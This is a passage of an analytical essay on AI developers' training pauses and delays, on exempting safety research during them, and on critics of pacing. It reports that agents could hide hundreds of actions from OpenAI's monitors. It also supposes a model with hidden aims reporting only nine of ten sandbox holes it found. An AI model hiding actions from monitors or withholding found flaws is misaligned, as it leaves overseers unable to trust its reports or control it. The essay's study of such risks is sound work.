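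One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February but released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the danger. In this case, the pause also helped people who had nothing to do with OpenAI.

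OpenAI could probably have run the same tests without stopping its training, but the models in training might then have found the weaknesses first. The second search, during the September pause, found serious weaknesses that the first had missed, which suggests that returns had not diminished much after August. OpenAI's account of its repairs still needs an outside check. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said that it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses, but the two organisations had not verified this when they published in October.

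Less is known about GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the model's rollout on 28 September after OpenAI researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The article doesn't mention a fix or a new release date. Halting a public release also doesn't necessarily stop internal use.

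Of the four delays, only Anthropic's did not follow an incident or a worrying test. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of the company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has not said publicly what result would satisfy it, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the six weeks were long enough.

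Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether the delay is real. Anthropic might have just finished the first stage of training for other models and already planned to spend these weeks and computers on later stages. METR's team at Anthropic could check this by comparing the company's earlier training schedule with how it used its computers in November and December.

Commercial pressure could also affect how a company uses the time. In a scenario from *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a LessWrong forum discussion, Anthropic discovers that several of its safety arguments have failed while it is two months ahead of its rivals. It loses perhaps $2 billion of its market value every day, so it chooses the cheapest fixes, which might change how the model behaves without removing the cause. The real delay has caused no such panic so far. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on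 the day of the announcement, though a single day's price is weak evidence of why they rose, and the company had not admitted that any safeguard had failed.

### Can safety research continue during a delay?

A delay does less harm if it stops a new model from doing capability research (work to make future models more capable) but lets it keep helping with safety. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait has an exemption of this kind.

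OpenAI's experience in August suggests that safety research is hard to exempt when a company pauses AI research in an emergency. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. The order covered kinds of work that safety researchers need as much as anyone else. OpenAI later let some jobs resume after checking them individually, and it gave safety and alignment work priority when moving jobs to more secure systems.

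Sorting research by its purpose is harder than sorting computer jobs, because safety work such as catching reward hacking can also make the next model more capable. It makes more sense to ask where the results will go. The laboratory with 1,000 methods might use these rules during a review:

| Work for the new model | Effect on the next model's capabilities | During the review |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for holes in a sandbox | Little | Allow, in a sealed copy |
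| Testing older models for dishonesty | Little | Allow |
| Judging or inventing alignment methods | Possibly large, once the laboratory trains with them | Allow, but do not use the results in training |
| Writing code for training runs | Direct | Wait |

The third rule will be the hardest to enforce. A researcher who has read 1,000 verdicts can't forget them, and may start training with the winning method for what seem like independent reasons. An embedded evaluator could reduce this problem by withholding the verdicts until the review ends, or by showing them only to staff who don't train models.

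A model can also do harm through safety work alone. If it has hidden aims, it could find ten security holes in a sandbox and report only nine. The laboratory would then trust the sandbox more than it did before the search. Reviewers should therefore have another model repeat part of the work.

These limits reduce the downside of waiting but don't remove it. Developers also lose most of the benefit of an exemption if they have no staff or computers free for safety work. RogerDearnaley reads Amodei's November essay to mean that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If that is right, part of the gain from Anthropic's delay will come from moving those researchers, which it could have done without postponing anything.

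### Critics of pacing

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits. But he thinks developers have reached the most dangerous stage of AI development and should slow down enough to get through it safely.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this would be enough. He says Amodei must believe that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while setting a good example. Mowshowitz calls that example "woefully inadequate". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book Bostrom discusses, go further and want a worldwide ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it.

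Such critics think that the danger is great but that a few weeks of today's safety work would hardly lower it. A two-month review might then fail the test because it removes too little danger, which is also why it fails for an optimist, who thinks there is little danger to remove. The optimist would skip the review, while the pessimist would keep the model out of use until somebody found a method that worked. A gate that blocks models by default could satisfy some pessimists.

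Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to pacing for a different reason. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and keep newcomers out. His first point identifies a harm that the test leaves out. The test counts the harm done by waiting, but not the harm done by giving someone the power to make others wait. That second harm is probably small when reviewers can delay one decision for 60 days and a court can overturn their refusals. It would be much larger if a government could halt all frontier research indefinitely.

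Bostrom lists other ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more. Badly written rules could produce paperwork that adds cost without reducing risk. An exemption for national security could push research into military projects, and a temporary halt could become permanent. Most of these dangers apply far more to a general moratorium than to the review of one trust decision, but useless paperwork is a danger for both.

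He thinks a leading company that voluntarily gives up part of its lead runs fewer of these risks, because its pause ends when a rival catches up. Anthropic's postponement is a similar case. But if Anthropic's lead were three months, two six-week delays would use it up.
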